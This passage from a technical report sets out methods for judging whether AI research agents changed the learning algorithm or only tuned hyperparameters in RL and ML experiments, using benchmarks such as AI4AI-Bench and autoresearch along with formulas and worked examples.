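All three schemes classify only the learning rate and the wider network the same way. Lim and colleagues' scheme puts every row in the same category, and their annotation rules list reward shaping within an algorithm as execution. This makes the scheme poorly suited to judging RL runs, where switching between PPO and SAC changes the objective, the use of old data and the critics. The scheme would count it as a change if the agent gave up RL and trained the policy to imitate expert moves.

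The decaying entropy coefficient is the hardest case for the other two ways of drawing the line. Chi and colleagues mention schedules alongside objectives and update rules when they describe algorithm design, but a linear decay is specified by just two numbers, a start and an end value, so it could also count as tuning. On a design-space map, its classification depends on whether the experts decided to record schedules.

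The edits to the zero-weight loss term and the library flag both change what the program learns from. The extra loss term, for example, influences the learned weights only after the edit. Both edits look like tuning in a diff because the agent changes one value in a configuration file. They would also count as tuning under a definition based on the agent's interface, such as the split by Ferreira and colleagues between setting listed values and editing code.

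The shaped reward exposes a weakness in the design-space method, because Goldie and colleagues' six modules don't include the reward. An expert using their list would have to classify the edit as a change to the training loop or as outside the design space, so the same ordinary trick could look either trivial or radical.

### Why no line is clean

A programmer can turn any choice between two procedures into a number. Take an old loss and a new one and write

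$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{new}}.$$

Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 replaces the loss, and a classical optimiser can make that change. Automated tuning has long included the choice of algorithm. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) notes that methods for algorithm selection and configuration choose among candidate algorithms or parameter settings.

Prioritised replay already has such a number in its usual formula. The probability of drawing experience $i$ is

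$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p_i$ is its priority. Suppose the buffer holds two experiences with priorities 4 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the program draws each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it draws the first 67% of the time, and with $\alpha = 1$, 80% of the time. Going from 0 to 0.5 introduces prioritised replay and going from 0.5 to 1 tunes it, though both edits change the same exponent by the same amount. There is still a real difference between them. At zero the priorities have no effect on what the program learns from, and at every positive value they do.

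Other parameters, such as PPO's clip range, have no specific value at which tuning becomes an algorithmic change. Widening the range from 0.2 to 0.3 is tuning. Setting it to 1,000 effectively removes the clip, because it stays in the code but almost never takes effect.

Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) build this kind of parameter on purpose in *AutoAssumption*. Their system takes published algorithms for running and compressing language models (not RL), changes one assumption at a time, and derives a new algorithm from the result. Ideally the new algorithm has a "dial", a parameter with one value that restores the parent algorithm. Before running any benchmark, they check that the program reproduces its parent at that value. An RL reviewer could ask an agent for the same dial and check. If the program doesn't reproduce the old behaviour at that value, the agent has changed something else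 as well.

An LLM can also make a tuning change look like an algorithmic one by writing it as new code, as it did in the *RLDiscover* program that halved DQN's critic loss.

### Algorithmic, new and useful

People often ask whether an agent "really did research" when they want to know three things: whether it changed the algorithm, whether the change is new to the field, and whether it helps. Each question needs different evidence, and the answers often differ.

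The Sokoban task in *AI4AI-Bench* is a clear example of a useful algorithmic change. The starting code used GRPO and solved 17% of the held-out boards. Several submissions replaced GRPO with imitation learning. They generated boards, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model on those labels. These submissions solved every held-out board. Imitation learning is an old idea, though, and one submission used DAgger, a well-known version in which the policy acts and a teacher supplies the right moves for the situations it reaches. This approach also works only where something can compute the best move, which rules out many RL problems.

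Departing from known methods does not guarantee a good result. In Yang and colleagues' study, none of the 23 out-of-space methods reached the top quarter for its task. Ten of the 72 combinations of agent, task and reference condition matched or beat the best human result, and eight of those ten used a method at most two modules away from a human one. All ten combined the predictions of several models, which is a standard technique. On weather forecasting, however, the best agent method differed from the nearest human method in three modules and had a lower error than the best human method (0.207 against 0.217).

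Some of the most useful edits aren't algorithmic. In one language-model run that Lim and colleagues describe, the agent found that a configuration file was accidentally cutting answers off at 2,048 tokens. After the agent removed the limit, two trained models each solved seven of 30 competition problems, up from one and two.

Novelty is the hardest of these properties to establish. A large distance from the human methods may only mean that the researchers missed a paper. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' descriptions of their edits on language tasks with 1.1 million abstracts from before 2024. They warn that close similarity doesn't prove the agent retrieved the idea, because people can describe the same mechanism in standard or unusual words. For the same reason, low similarity doesn't prove an idea is new. Sadalski and colleagues require a variant to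 differ from every known algorithm on at least one input. This test catches exact duplicates, but a known algorithm with a changed constant could still pass.

Most reviewers don't need to assess novelty. Someone who says that an agent improved an RL algorithm has to show that the algorithm changed and that the change helped. They also have to search the literature only if they claim the change is a discovery.

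### A rule for reviewers

For deciding whether an edit is algorithmic, Chi and colleagues' principle is the best starting point, provided the reviewer applies it to the code that runs and not to the form of the diff. Write down the steps by which the program turns experience into weight updates, once for the starting code and once for the edited code. Then compare them:

- The edit is a **tuning change** if the steps and their inputs are the same and only fixed numbers, the training time or the size of the network differ. A schedule that depends only on the training step belongs here too.
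- The edit is an **algorithmic change** if a term, an input or an operation begins or ceases to affect the updates, even if the agent only flipped a flag or raised a weight from zero.
- It is also an **algorithmic change** if a former constant now responds to something the program measures during training, as the weight of PPO's adaptive KL penalty does.

By this rule, the first three of the eight edits in the table are tuning and the other five are algorithmic. Multiplying every reward by ten is tuning, while adding a reward for progress towards the goal is algorithmic.

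A few edits will still be hard to classify, mostly those that move a parameter to the end of its range. Moving $\lambda$ in PPO's advantage estimate from 0.95 to 0.99 is tuning. Moving it to exactly 1 makes the intermediate predictions of $V$ cancel out, so it is an algorithmic change under a strict reading of the rule, though few researchers would call it one. A reviewer counting edits should mark such cases as borderline and give the total with and without them.

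## Classifying the edits in a trajectory

That rule classifies one edit at a time, but a trajectory can contain dozens, some of which never affected anything. To measure how much of a run was tuning, a reviewer follows five steps, each of which can change the result: recovering the edits, discarding those that never ran, labeling the rest, having a second person label a sample, and finally counting the labels.

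### Recovering what ran

Classification should start from the training runs the agent launched, not from its messages. The record of each run should include the exact code, configuration, seed, running time and score. Comparing a run's code and configuration with those of the run it was based on then shows what the agent changed. The earlier run is usually the previous one, but some scaffolds branch from older runs.

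The configuration matters because an agent can sweep hyperparameters without editing any code. For example, a shell command that loops over five learning rates launches five runs but looks like one action in a log, and a reviewer who reads only the code diffs would miss it.

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun et al., 2026) reconstructed trajectories in this way for Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. For Codex, it saved a Git commit whenever the agent produced a submission. For MLEvolve, it used the scaffold's journal, which gives every version one parent. It merged neighbouring versions with identical code and dropped human resubmissions in which the score changed but the code did not. In RL, such reruns should get their own label, because running the same code on new seeds can be a careful check for noise or an attempt to get a lucky score.

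The next step is to discard edits that affected no completed run. These include code that the agent overwrote before running it, code that crashed, functions that nothing calls, and settings that the program ignores. Ignored settings are the hardest to spot. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), a study separate from *RLDiscover*, describes 10,469 experiments in which two LLM agents configured video classifiers. For part of the project, the program ignored the loss function named in the configuration file and averaged over the video frames even when the file asked for a learned weighting. Anyone labelling the configuration files would have recorded changes that never took effect. Li estimates that silent misconfigurations affected about 8,975 experiments before human debugging fixed them.

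You can catch such cases by printing the settings the program actually uses, counting the calls to any new function, or running a few updates with and without the edit on the same seed. If the resulting weights are identical, the edit has had no effect so far.

Keeping the discarded edits in a second list is useful. A new loss function is probably more likely to crash than a new learning rate, so the edits that survive can understate how often the agent tried to change the algorithm. For example, a count of working edits would leave out the hinted agent's failed diffusion model on the replay-buffer task.

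### Labelling the edits and checking the labels

The next step is to split each remaining diff into its separate changes and apply the rule to each one, since most diffs will contain several. In AI4AI-Bench, the average submission matched 3.13 of the eight families of change.

It helps to read the diff before the agent's description of it, because the description can misclassify the edit. An agent may call a larger entropy coefficient a new exploration method, although the edit is tuning, or describe switching on prioritised replay, which changes the algorithm, as updating the default settings.

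He and colleagues labeled edit descriptions in their study of agents that modify language-model training and prompting code. They first grouped 187 descriptions from public logs of other systems into nine categories, which covered 96.4% of that sample. The categories include optimizer, scheduling, architecture, data, regularization and numerical changes. A program then assigned each new edit to a category by looking for keywords in a one-sentence description, which the agent usually wrote.

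As a check, an LLM labelled 200 of the same edits, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both labellers kept their overall proportions but labelled at random. Suppose two people each call 80 of 100 edits tuning and agree on 90 of them. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.69. The correction matters most when nearly every edit is tuning, because two careless labellers who always write "tuning" would agree every time.

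A kappa of 0.84 is high, but it only shows that two readers interpreted the descriptions similarly. It doesn't show that the descriptions matched the code. One of the study's sample edits is labelled "data", although it halves the batch size and lengthens the text sequences without changing the data source. A better check would give the second labeller the diff and hide both the description and the score, because knowing that an edit worked may tempt a labeller to classify it as an algorithm change.

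The studies differ in what they labelled as well as how.

| Study | What it labelled | Basis for the label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | final submission compared with the starting code | code diff, read by one LLM | none reported |
| He and colleagues | each edit the loop accepted | description of the edit | kappa of 0.84 on 200 edits |
| Yan and colleagues | each step from one version to the next | diff, surrounding code and score | independent annotator and a hand audit |

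In the first row, an agent that tried five new loss functions and then went back to the original would look like a tuner. The second row favors edits that reliably raise the score a little, because a loop that accepts only improvements filters out failed experiments. Yan and colleagues' method comes closest to recording what an agent did. Its labels come from small models trained to imitate a larger one, and agreement was lowest on the purpose of an edit, which requires the most interpretation.

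### Counting the edits

The simplest summary is the share of edits that were algorithmic. It can be misleading because an edit tested in a 15-minute run counts as much as one tested in a two-hour run. Suppose an LLM agent on an RL task makes 20 edits, of which 14 change the learning rate or other optimiser settings, four change the network size and two replace the loss. The score rises from 100 to 160.

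| Edits | Number | Training time | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser settings | 14 | 3.5 hours | 10 |
| Network size | 4 | 2 hours | 5 |
| New loss | 2 | 4.5 hours | 45 |

Algorithmic changes made up 10% of the edits in this run, but accounted for 45% of the training time and 75% of the gain in score. A reviewer should report all three figures, because the agent could be described as a tuner or as an inventor depending on which one is used.

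The third figure is the least certain. It measures each edit's gain as the difference between its score and the previous program's, so one lucky seed can produce a large apparent gain. It also depends on the order of the edits, because a new loss may work only after the agent has lowered the learning rate. Removing one edit at a time from the final program and retraining on several seeds gives a better estimate but takes more compute.

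He and colleagues also measured how varied the edits were. They took the 20 most recent accepted edits and calculated the entropy of their categories,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of edits in category $c$. If the 20 edits above fall into three categories, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). An even spread over nine categories would give $\ln 9$ = 2.20. Since 20 edits don't divide evenly by nine, the highest value a real window can reach is 2.18. Taking $e^H$ makes the figures easier to read. An entropy of 0.80 is equivalent to using 2.2 categories equally often.

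On an instruction-tuning task, the entropy fell from 1.76 after 30 iterations to 1.18 after 300, equivalent to going from about 5.8 equally used categories to 3.3. The agents increasingly made the same kinds of change, although the text of their diffs remained as varied as before. Over the same period, the gains inside the loop increasingly exceeded those on held-out tests.

Algorithmic edits can also produce low entropy. Fourteen new loss functions, four new architectures and two new data filters would also score 0.80. On a task about mathematical reasoning, 61% of the late edits were variants of either raising a sampling temperature, which is tuning, or adding a loss term for arithmetic, which is algorithmic. Tuning can also produce high entropy, because a new batch size, a new learning rate and a wider network may fall into three categories. Entropy is useful for spotting a run that has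 become repetitive, but it can't replace the share of algorithmic edits.

### The largest count so far: AI4AI-Bench

The benchmark by Chi and colleagues, published in August 2026, has the clearest published count of tuning and algorithmic submissions. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to improve the training code, with unlimited access to a test score that takes little compute. It then submits only the code. On the eight tasks that involve training, the researchers use that code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, then score the best of the last three checkpoints with an evaluator the agent couldn't access. They run the original code through the same procedure to get the baseline.

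The study tested six systems: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) in Codex, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in Claude Code. Varying the level of reasoning effort produced 29 configurations. Each configuration attempted all ten tasks once, for a total of 290 attempts.

To combine such different tasks, the researchers convert each result $x$ to a common scale:

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1\,\dfrac{x - x_\perp}{x_b - x_\perp} & \text{if } x \text{ is no better than the baseline} \\[2ex] 0.1 + 0.9\,\dfrac{x - x_b}{x^* - x_b} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

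Here $x_b$ is the baseline, $x^*$ is the best possible result, and $x_\perp$ is the result of a model that knows nothing about the task. For some metrics the researchers first flip the sign or take a logarithm. The original code always scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. On Sokoban, where the baseline solves 17% of boards, a submission that solved 54.9% scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.379 / 0.83 = 0.51. An attempt that returns no model scores 0.

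The mean score over all 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 of them scored below the code they were supposed to improve. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. The table shows the raw results for the two RL tasks, from the lowest effort level to the highest. Codex has six levels and Claude Code has five, though Kimi K3 ran only at the highest. A dash means the attempt produced no model.

| System | Sokoban: share of boards solved (baseline 0.170) | Image generation: aesthetic score (baseline 5.84) |
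|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.211, 0.234 | 12.1, 8.98, 8.42, 14.4, 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.043, 0.000, 0.895, 0.240, 0.232 | 6.13, 5.86, 5.82, 4.49, 6.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.186 | 9.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.092, 0.883, –, 1.00, 0.549, 1.00 | 5.82, –, 6.83, 5.77, 5.92, 8.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.221, –, 0.184, 0.086, 0.266, 0.998 | 5.54, 5.54, 5.85, 6.62, 5.96, 6.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | –, 0.154, –, 0.125, –, – | 5.11, 5.54, 5.56, 5.62, 5.74, 6.53 |

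On Sokoban, 17 of the 29 attempts beat the baseline, six did worse and six produced no model. Eight attempts solved at least 88% of the boards and one solved 55%, but none of the others got above 27%. The attempts that reached a perfect score had replaced RL with imitation learning.

On the image task, 17 attempts also beat the baseline, but ten did so by less than one point. With one attempt per configuration, gains that small could be noise. The other seven improved the score by 2.6 to 11.9 points, and five of those attempts were by Claude Opus 5. Training on this task optimises the same aesthetic score that the benchmark measures, so the result shows that the new code optimises that score better, but not necessarily that it produces better pictures.

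The researchers left out Kimi K3 and had an LLM sort the remaining 280 submissions. Seventeen contained no change that the LLM could classify. Of the other 263, 141 (54%) left the learning procedure alone and 122 (46%) changed it. Among the algorithmic families the paper gives figures for, the loss was the most common target (87 submissions), followed by supervision (66) and training data (21). These figures cover all ten tasks, eight of which are not RL. Chi and colleagues have released every scored submission, so anyone could repeat the count for the two RL tasks.

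### Whether the algorithmic edits caused the higher scores

Submissions that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, and the others averaged 0.126. The gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agents chose what to edit, and Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems changed the learning procedure more often. Some of the gap may therefore reflect better agents rather than better kinds of edit. Submissions that changed the learning procedure still scored higher within four of the five models, which suggests that differences between agents don't explain the whole gap.

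The mix of tasks is harder to rule out. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so one task accounts for nearly half of the gap. Other tasks could distort the gap less visibly. For example, suppose every submission scores 0.4 on an easy task and 0.1 on a hard one, with equally many submissions on each. If eight in ten submissions are algorithmic on the easy task and two in ten on the hard one, algorithmic submissions average 0.34 overall and tuning submissions 0.16, even though the kind of edit makes no difference on either task. Comparing the two kinds within each task would remove this problem.

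The scale also favors risky changes. Total failure lowers the score by at most 0.1 from the baseline, while a perfect result raises it by 0.9. An algorithmic change that fails completely four times out of five and solves the task once would average 0.20, twice the baseline score. That is a good bet for someone who can run many attempts and keep the best, but a worse one for someone who must use the result of a single run.

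Algorithmic submissions nearly always include tuning. Of the 263 submissions, 96% changed how long the program trains or how often it saves. A submission with a new loss, a longer schedule and a different learning rate counts as algorithmic, even if the longer schedule produced all the gain.

A causal reading is still convincing on Sokoban, because the jump is huge and imitation learning would plausibly produce it. Across the whole benchmark, algorithmic submissions did better, but this doesn't show how much an agent would improve if told to change the algorithm.

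The share of algorithmic submissions rose with reasoning effort, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. But only Codex offers the lowest setting, so the 8% comes from at most 30 submissions, all by GPT-5.6 models. Across the five settings that both scaffolds share, the algorithmic share was 39%, 33%, 49%, 65% and 64%, which is a much smaller but still clear increase. The higher scores may come partly from extra trial and error, since in Codex the median number of evaluations rose with effort from 4 to 16 and the median number of edited lines from 18 to 246. More effort didn't always help. Opus 5 solved every Sokoban board at its three lower settings but fewer than a quarter at the top two.

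### Optimisers, schedules and distance in code

How a study defines its categories can reverse its conclusion. He and colleagues list five edits from late in a language-model pretraining run, which change the number of warm-up steps, the length of the learning-rate decay, the learning rate itself, a momentum coefficient and the weight decay. Two are labelled "optimizer" and three "scheduling". All five are tuning, because they only change fixed numbers, but a study that counts anything to do with optimisers and schedules as part of the algorithm would classify them all as algorithmic.

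By iteration 200 of that task, 74% of the accepted edits changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's hyperparameters. Two researchers could classify about three quarters of the same log differently without either misreading an edit. Readers therefore can't compare percentages from different studies until they know how each study classified optimisers and schedules. AI4AI-Bench has a smaller version of this problem with reweighted loss terms, so some of its 122 algorithmic submissions might count as tuning under the stricter rule.

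One way to avoid categories is to measure how far the code has moved. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, none of them RL. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had 100 steps per run. With three runs per task, this gave 324 trajectories. After every valid step, the researchers converted the program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a model trained on the flow of data through code. An agent's reach is the largest distance between any of its programs and the starting code:

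$$D_{\text{reach}} = \max_t \left\lVert \mathbf{e}_t - \mathbf{e}_{\text{base}} \right\rVert_2.$$

Agents that reached further did slightly better. The rank correlation between reach and final improvement was 0.115, with a p-value of 0.039, but this was one of twelve measures the researchers tested. When they split the tasks into those where improvements came easily and those where they didn't, the correlation fell to 0.043 and 0.026, neither statistically significant. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from differences between tasks, which also affect the score gap in AI4AI-Bench. The number of distinct clusters of programs that an agent tried had no relationship with its results (0.012).

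Embedding distance between code versions is also a poor substitute for labels. Deleting PPO's clip might barely move the embedding, while adding a long function that nothing calls could move it a lot. Zou and colleagues didn't formally check whether another embedding model would give the same results. A reviewer with thousands of versions could still use the distance to decide which diffs to read first.

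The study gives a reason not to treat small steps as a fault. Autoresearch, a simple agent that keeps an edit only if the validation score rises, had an average improvement of 0.192, nearly the same as the best of the six agents, a complex tree search with 0.193. It ranked first on the nine tasks where gains came easily. On the other nine it came sixth out of seven, counting an agent the researchers added. Their agent starts in the same greedy way and opens several branches once progress stalls. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, and a hyperparameter change doesn't count. This agent's average improvement was 0.208. The result mildly supports requiring algorithmic changes once tuning stops working, but the new agent also searched differently, so the requirement may not explain the higher average.

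### Humans and agents on the same competitions

A tuning share is easier to interpret next to a human figure. Yan and colleagues compared 430 human trajectories with 18 Codex runs and 13 MLEvolve searches on seven Kaggle competitions, none of which were RL tasks. Both scaffolds used the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and had 12 hours.

They define a pivot as an edit that changes the backbone (the main pretrained network), the representation of the data, the objective or the validation scheme. Humans pivoted in 25% of their steps, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. The description of agents as mostly making local adjustments therefore fits Codex but not MLEvolve. As in Yang and colleagues' study, both agents ran on the same model, so the scaffold must account for much of the difference.

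MLEvolve gained little from its many pivots. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three steps after a pivot as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. Humans averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve averaged −0.008. Among the top humans, 9% of eligible versions returned to an approach the person had set aside, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned to an earlier approach once in all of its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

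With broad labels such as "model changes" and "ensembling" (combining the predictions of several models), Codex was about as similar to the top humans as groups of humans were to one another, but finer labels showed a clear difference. In 78% of its ensembling edits, Codex only reweighted models it already had, while the top humans most often added a new model. In RL, a label such as "changed the loss" could hide a similar difference, because it would cover both adding a new term and changing the coefficient on an old one.

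The human figures may be too high. Kaggle records only the versions that people chose to save, so if someone tries ten learning rates on a home computer and uploads the winner, only one edit is recorded. The gaps remained when Yan and colleagues counted only scored human submissions, and when they applied the same filters to the agents as to the humans, but neither check can recover work that people did outside Kaggle. The human rate is best read as a rough guide to what competitors publish.

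### A claim that agents do more than tune

Li disputes the view that agents mostly tune hyperparameters. In the 10,469 experiments, versions of Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 27 days configuring programs that detect collisions in dashcam videos. They chose one of six pretrained networks to extract features, one of five encoders to process the frames in order, a loss function and training settings. Li reports that architecture explains 94% of the variation in performance and hyperparameters explain 6%, and concludes that the agents carried out a genuine architecture search.

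The 94% comes from an analysis of variance. It groups experiments by architecture and calculates

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the group averages}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

The share of score variation explained by architecture, $\eta^2$, shows how much architectures differ in quality, not how the agents spent their time. Suppose an agent tries a poor architecture ten times, with scores around 0.5, and then runs 90 experiments that only tune a good one, with scores around 0.8. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02, $\eta^2$ is 0.95, even though 90% of the experiments were tuning.

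In Li's own check on a second dataset, architecture still explained 75% of the variation among 31 configurations chosen at random, without an LLM. Since random choices can also produce a high figure, a high figure can't be evidence that agents search well. The 94% also depends on how often the agents tried each architecture, and it fell to 50% when Li sampled ten experiments from each group. The main calculation uses 838 experiments, about 8% of the total, because many of the others ran before the bug fixes or lacked readable configuration records.

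The setup also gave Li's agents less reason to tune. In each cycle an agent proposed three to five configurations. Its instructions required the proposals to be diverse, and a separate program swept hyperparameters around the promising ones. An agent that has to do its own tuning and is told only to raise the score works under quite different conditions.

The comparison with random search is more relevant, but the agents had a head start. Li reports a score of 0.985 for the agents after 50 experiments and 0.965 for random search. The agents' count starts after the last bug fix, when they had already seen the results of more than 7,000 experiments, some of them faulty, and had found the best feature extractor. Random search had no earlier results to draw on. Both scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's headline result, a best validation score of 0.9245 for the whole project.

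At least once, the agents proposed an option outside the original design space. After the bug fixes, they suggested joining the features from three pretrained networks. They tried more than 50 variants, and the best ranked tenth overall. This is better evidence for Li's conclusion than the 94%, because the agents came up with a structural change themselves. However, the change affected only the model's inputs and left the loss and update rule as they were. Counting how many of the agents' own proposals were structural and how many only changed a number would have answered the question more directly.

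## Comparing the agent with plain tuning on the same budget

Counting an agent's edits shows what it changed, but not which change raised the score. To find that out, a reviewer needs a matched tuning control, which is the old algorithm tuned with as many runs and as much compute as the agent had.

### The two-by-two test

The full test uses four scores, for the old and the new algorithm, each with default and with tuned settings. Suppose an agent starts from a PPO program that scores 100 and returns a program with a new loss and new settings that scores 140. A reviewer tunes the original program on the same budget and gets 130, then runs the new loss with the original settings and gets 105. (All four scores are invented.)

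| | Default settings | Tuned settings | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| New algorithm | 105 | 140 | 35 |
| Gain from the new algorithm | 5 | 10 | |

The program improved by 40 points, but plain tuning of the old algorithm gives 30 of them. Once both algorithms are tuned, the new one is 10 points better. That 10-point gain is the relevant figure for deciding whether to adopt the new loss, since the alternative is to tune the old algorithm.

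The two rows also show how far the new algorithm depends on its settings. The interaction is the difference between the two gains from tuning:

$$(140 - 105) - (130 - 100) = 5.$$

The interaction between tuning and the algorithm is positive here because the new loss benefits more from tuning than the old one does, perhaps because it needs a different learning rate. The credit each change gets therefore depends on which is made first. Tuning gets 30 points and the algorithm gets 10 if tuning comes first, but tuning gets 35 and the algorithm gets 5 if the algorithm comes first. It's better to publish all four scores (with neither change, each change alone, and both) than to pick one order.

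A large interaction can make a good algorithm look bad. If the new loss had scored 60 with the old settings and 140 after tuning, someone who tried it only with the old settings would have discarded it, even though it beats the old algorithm by 10 when both are tuned.

The agent's run already supplies two of the four scores, the baseline and the final result. The new algorithm with default settings needs only one training run per seed. For hyperparameters that the old algorithm doesn't have, the first values the agent tried are a reasonable default. Tuning the old algorithm takes much more compute, about as much as the agent's run. All four scores need several seeds. If each has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error is 4.2 points for the 10-point difference and 6 points for the interaction.

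### The precedent of PPO and TRPO

Human researchers have made the mistake this test guards against, and PPO is the best-known case. Its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO replaced that limit with a simpler clipped objective and earned higher rewards, so many people credited the clipping.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained small additions that the TRPO code lacked. These additions rescaled the rewards, normalised the observations and lowered the learning rate during training, among other things. The researchers tested PPO and TRPO on simulated robots, each with and without the additions, and found that the additions accounted for most of PPO's advantage in reward.

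Some of those additions were not tuning in this report's sense. For example, a rescaling that responds to the rewards seen so far changes the learning procedure. A control that only adjusted TRPO's learning rate would therefore have missed much of the explanation. When an agent's program combines a main idea with several smaller changes, the comparison should give the old algorithm every smaller change it can use.

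### What the budget has to include

Total training time, including time spent on failed runs, is usually the best basis for comparing an agent with plain tuning. Suppose an agent launches 24 training runs on an RL task. Sixteen take 15 minutes each and eight crash within a minute, so the agent uses a little over four hours of training. Plain tuning with 24 complete runs would take six hours, about half as much again, while 16 complete runs would be close to a fair match. The number of runs should be reported alongside the training time because every extra run is another chance of a lucky score.

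Failed runs can take up much of an agent's effort. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied AIDE, a scaffold that searches a tree of program versions, on nine tabular prediction tasks, not RL tasks. Only 54.7% of its program versions ran without an error, and 46% of the bugs it encountered were repeats. When the researchers gave all branches a shared list of known bugs, the share of working versions rose to 79.0%. A classical optimiser that only changes listed values avoids most such bugs, though it can still choose settings that crash the program. The control's training time shouldn't be cut to make up for the agent's bugs, because they result from letting the agent edit code.

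Someone choosing between an agent and a classical optimiser should count the cost of running the LLM. That cost can be left out when the question is whether the new algorithm caused the gain, because the LLM's thinking time does not train the policy.

Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to match. The LLM was probably trained on many papers and programs that use PPO, while random search has only the ranges it is given. Narrow ranges around good values do much of the optimiser's search in advance, and very wide ones waste its trials. One remedy is to have the agent's LLM write the ranges and suggest the starting point, then let a classical optimiser choose the values. Another is to run the same agent with instructions to change only hyperparameters. In either case, the first trial should use the starting code's own settings, because otherwise the tuned program can end up worse than the untuned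 one.

### Classical tuning against agents on autoresearch

The most detailed comparison comes from language-model training. Autoresearch, the simple agent that keeps an edit only if the score improves, is from a public repository by Andrej Karpathy. The LLM can change anything in the training script of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. Each version trains for five minutes on one GPU. The score is the number of bits per byte the trained model uses to encode unseen text, so lower is better.

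Ferreira and colleagues ran each of nine methods on this task three times, with a different seed and 24 hours of training time for each run. The classical optimisers could tune 14 hyperparameters, including the model's depth, attention pattern and learning rates. The table gives the main results and some results with stronger LLMs.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Runs that ran out of memory |
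|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | whole script | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole script | 0.9826 | 3% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
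| Qwen3.5-27B limited to the settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Starting script | | about 0.991 | |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods beat LLM agents, even when the agents can edit the code. The results support this for Qwen and Gemini. The classical optimisers also matched the Qwen agent in about a quarter of the time. The conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6, whose average was better than CMA-ES's and only 0.0002 behind TPE's. The standard deviations across seeds were about ten times that gap, so Opus and TPE effectively tied.

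The Opus agent could rewrite the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and it improved the score by about 0.014. TPE improved it by the same amount through tuning alone, so a gain of this size didn't require changes to the algorithm. The agent may still have found a useful algorithmic change and then tuned it poorly. Running TPE on the agent's final script would help to settle this, but Ferreira and colleagues don't report such a test.

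The best result came from a hybrid method that could only tune settings. CMA-ES proposes every setting, but in 30% of the trials an LLM receives the proposal, CMA-ES's current estimate of where good settings lie, and the recent results, and can replace the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The LLM changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose short-range attention, which saves memory. The new setting gave the best result so far.

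It's less clear why the hybrid works. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues break down, the LLM made 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements, so its own suggestions weren't unusually successful. They may have helped indirectly, because CMA-ES also learns from the LLM's trials. With Qwen3.5-27B, raising the LLM's share of the choices from 30% to 50% improved the average score slightly, from 0.9763 to 0.9746, but raising it to 80% worsened the score to 0.9902, almost the same as the starting script's score.

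### Restricting the same agent to tuning

A second control had nearly the opposite result. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, none of them RL. Each agent had eight GPUs for 12 hours, and a separate agent scored its work on test data that the first agent never saw. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published models by an average of 10.4%.

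On six of the benchmarks, the researchers also ran Opus with the same budget but allowed it only to tune the hyperparameters listed in the configuration. Opus had to let random search or TPE choose the values, and it could not change the loss, the architecture or the pretrained network. This design keeps the LLM's prior knowledge roughly equal in both conditions, which is difficult when the agent is compared only with a classical optimiser.

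| Benchmark | Settings of the published model | Gain of the unrestricted agent (mean of four runs) | Gain from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | tuned | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | fixed | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | fixed | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | tuned by search | 11.6% | 1.4% |
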